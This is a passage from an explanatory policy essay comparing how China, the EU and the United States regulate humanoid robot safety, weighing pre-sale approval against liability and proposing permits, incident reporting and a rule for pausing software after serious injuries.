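Research also covers some risks more than others. *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (Sárosi, 2025) reviews 121 studies published between 2021 and 2025. Most dealt with physical safety, and fewer with cybersecurity, standards or social and ethical questions. Fleet-wide failures are not among the review's four main subjects. The number of papers doesn't show how good they are, but a developer will probably find more established methods for handling collisions than for handling a mass restart.

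Makers' own data could fill some of these gaps, but Automation World's *Why Humanoid Robots May Be the Wrong Bet for Industrial Automation* (2026) claims that few makers provide credible figures on stability or reliability. Although the article argues against humanoids, the lack of public figures on injuries and operating hours supports this claim.

### Approval in China, the EU and the United States

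China is closest to having mandatory rules specifically for humanoids. Besides the ethics standard, MIIT has proposed eight others, which cover electrical safety, mechanical safety, chargers, electromagnetic compatibility, cryptography, sensitive personal data, data recording, and management of the whole machine (Stan, 2026, *China wants humanoid robots to have a one-click off switch for emotions*).

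Judging by these subjects, the mechanical standard could cover falls and contact, and the data-recording standard could let investigators determine who or what caused an accident. None of the standards is obviously about detecting children, refusing dangerous instructions or restarting a fleet, though the drafters could add tests for these. Like the ethics standard, they will probably not be ready before mid-2028.

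The six standards with the speed and grasping figures take effect sooner, on 1 April 2027, but RFID世界网's *首批六项人形机器人国标发布* (2026) describes them as recommended. A buyer or city could still require them in a contract. Xinhua also reports a target of at least 100 key humanoid standards by 2028, including methods for testing what the robots can do. Global Times' *China’s MIIT proposes mandatory ethics standard* (2026) says certain legged robots will need export licences from 29 December, but these licences concern possible military use and don't show that a robot is safe.

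The European Union's Machinery Regulation, which applies from 20 January 2027, requires makers to assess a machine's risks before selling it, including the risk that someone tampers with its software. Makers of most machines can do this themselves, but an outside body has to check some types, including those in which a system with "self-evolving behaviour" based on machine learning performs a safety function.

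It is unclear how many humanoids this requirement covers. A learned system that decides when to stop for a child performs a safety function, but a maker could argue that it doesn't evolve because its training ended before the sale. A maker could also avoid the outside check by assigning the safety function to a simple separate controller, even if a learned controller still makes most of the robot's decisions. ISO is revising its standard 13482 with the regulation in mind. If the EU formally recognises the revised standard, makers that follow it can presume they meet the legal requirements it covers.

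The regulation also requires anyone who makes a physical or digital change to a machine after sale to assess it again if the maker had not planned for the change, the change creates a new danger or increases a risk, and the machine then needs new protective measures. Regulators should accept a maker's claim that it had planned for regular updates only if its original assessment set limits on what an update may change.

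The AI Act will add duties for high-risk systems, including risk management, human oversight and reports of serious incidents. The EU has delayed these to 2 December 2027 for systems classed as high-risk because of their use, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that other EU laws already regulate. Until then, a talking android in a European shop has to disclose that it is AI, but the Act's high-risk duties don't apply to how it moves. How much those duties will add for a humanoid depends on which requirements fall under the Act and which fall under the Machinery Regulation.

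The United States seems to require no federal safety approval before a humanoid is sold. The FCC authorises its radio equipment and now blocks new foreign-made models, but doesn't test whether the robot could fall on someone. Companies have to tell the Consumer Product Safety Commission within 24 hours of learning about a defect that could create a substantial risk of injury, and the agency can seek a recall. Employers have duties towards their workers under separate rules. A bystander in a shop therefore depends mostly on the maker's caution, voluntary standards and the threat of a lawsuit.

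### Approval before sale or liability afterwards

The main reason to require approval is that bystanders haven't agreed to take part in a trial and can't judge the risk. Compensation is also a poor remedy for a child with a fractured skull. Liability works least well when a whole fleet fails. If a bad update made robots fall on 3,000 people and claims averaged $100,000, the company would owe $300 million, more than many young companies could pay. A company that a smaller failure would already bankrupt has little financial reason to prevent a larger one.

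Opponents of approval can reply that regulators would have to write tests for machines that change every few months. Approval may also protect large makers from competition, because they help draft the standards and can afford the tests more easily than small makers. It could delay a useful care robot for years, and it can give false confidence, because no affordable test shows that a fleet of 100,000 robots will be safe.

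Liability covers dangers that the people who wrote the safety rules didn't foresee. A maker that expects to pay for injuries has a reason to investigate near misses, and an insurer can charge more for a robot that falls often. The EU's new Product Liability Directive, which covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, gives makers a stronger incentive to prevent injuries. It treats software as a product, holds makers responsible for defects in updates they control, and lets a court presume a defect if a company withholds evidence that the court ordered it to disclose.

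Injured people may still struggle to show what happened. A shop, a remote operator, a software supplier and the maker can blame one another. Minor injuries rarely justify a lawsuit, and a settlement can keep a dangerous fault secret. The Chinese plan to require data recording is therefore promising, provided that investigators can obtain the records without the maker choosing which ones they see.

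Incident reporting would give both systems better evidence. Companies that run driverless cars in the United States have had to report certain crashes to the federal road safety agency since 2021, but nothing similar seems to exist for humanoids. Companies' own reports can be incomplete, however. Cruise agreed to penalties of $1.5 million and $500,000 in 2024 because its reports on the San Francisco crash had left out that its car dragged the pedestrian.

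Both systems are needed. Approval is most useful for catching failures that a short test can reveal, such as problems with stopping, contact forces, shared keys or behaviour without a network. A small first permit can then limit the harm from rarer faults. Compulsory insurance would pay for injuries, and any expansion of the permit would depend on makers' reports. Makers would report serious injuries within a day. Every three months, they would also report hours worked, falls and unplanned contacts for each software version.

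The permit also needs a rule for when to stop. At one serious injury per million hours of operation, 1,250 robots working 8 hours a day would cause an average of 0.3 serious injuries a month. Two or more would occur by chance in about one month in 27. A regulator could pause the newest software after a second serious injury in a month and accept an occasional false alarm.
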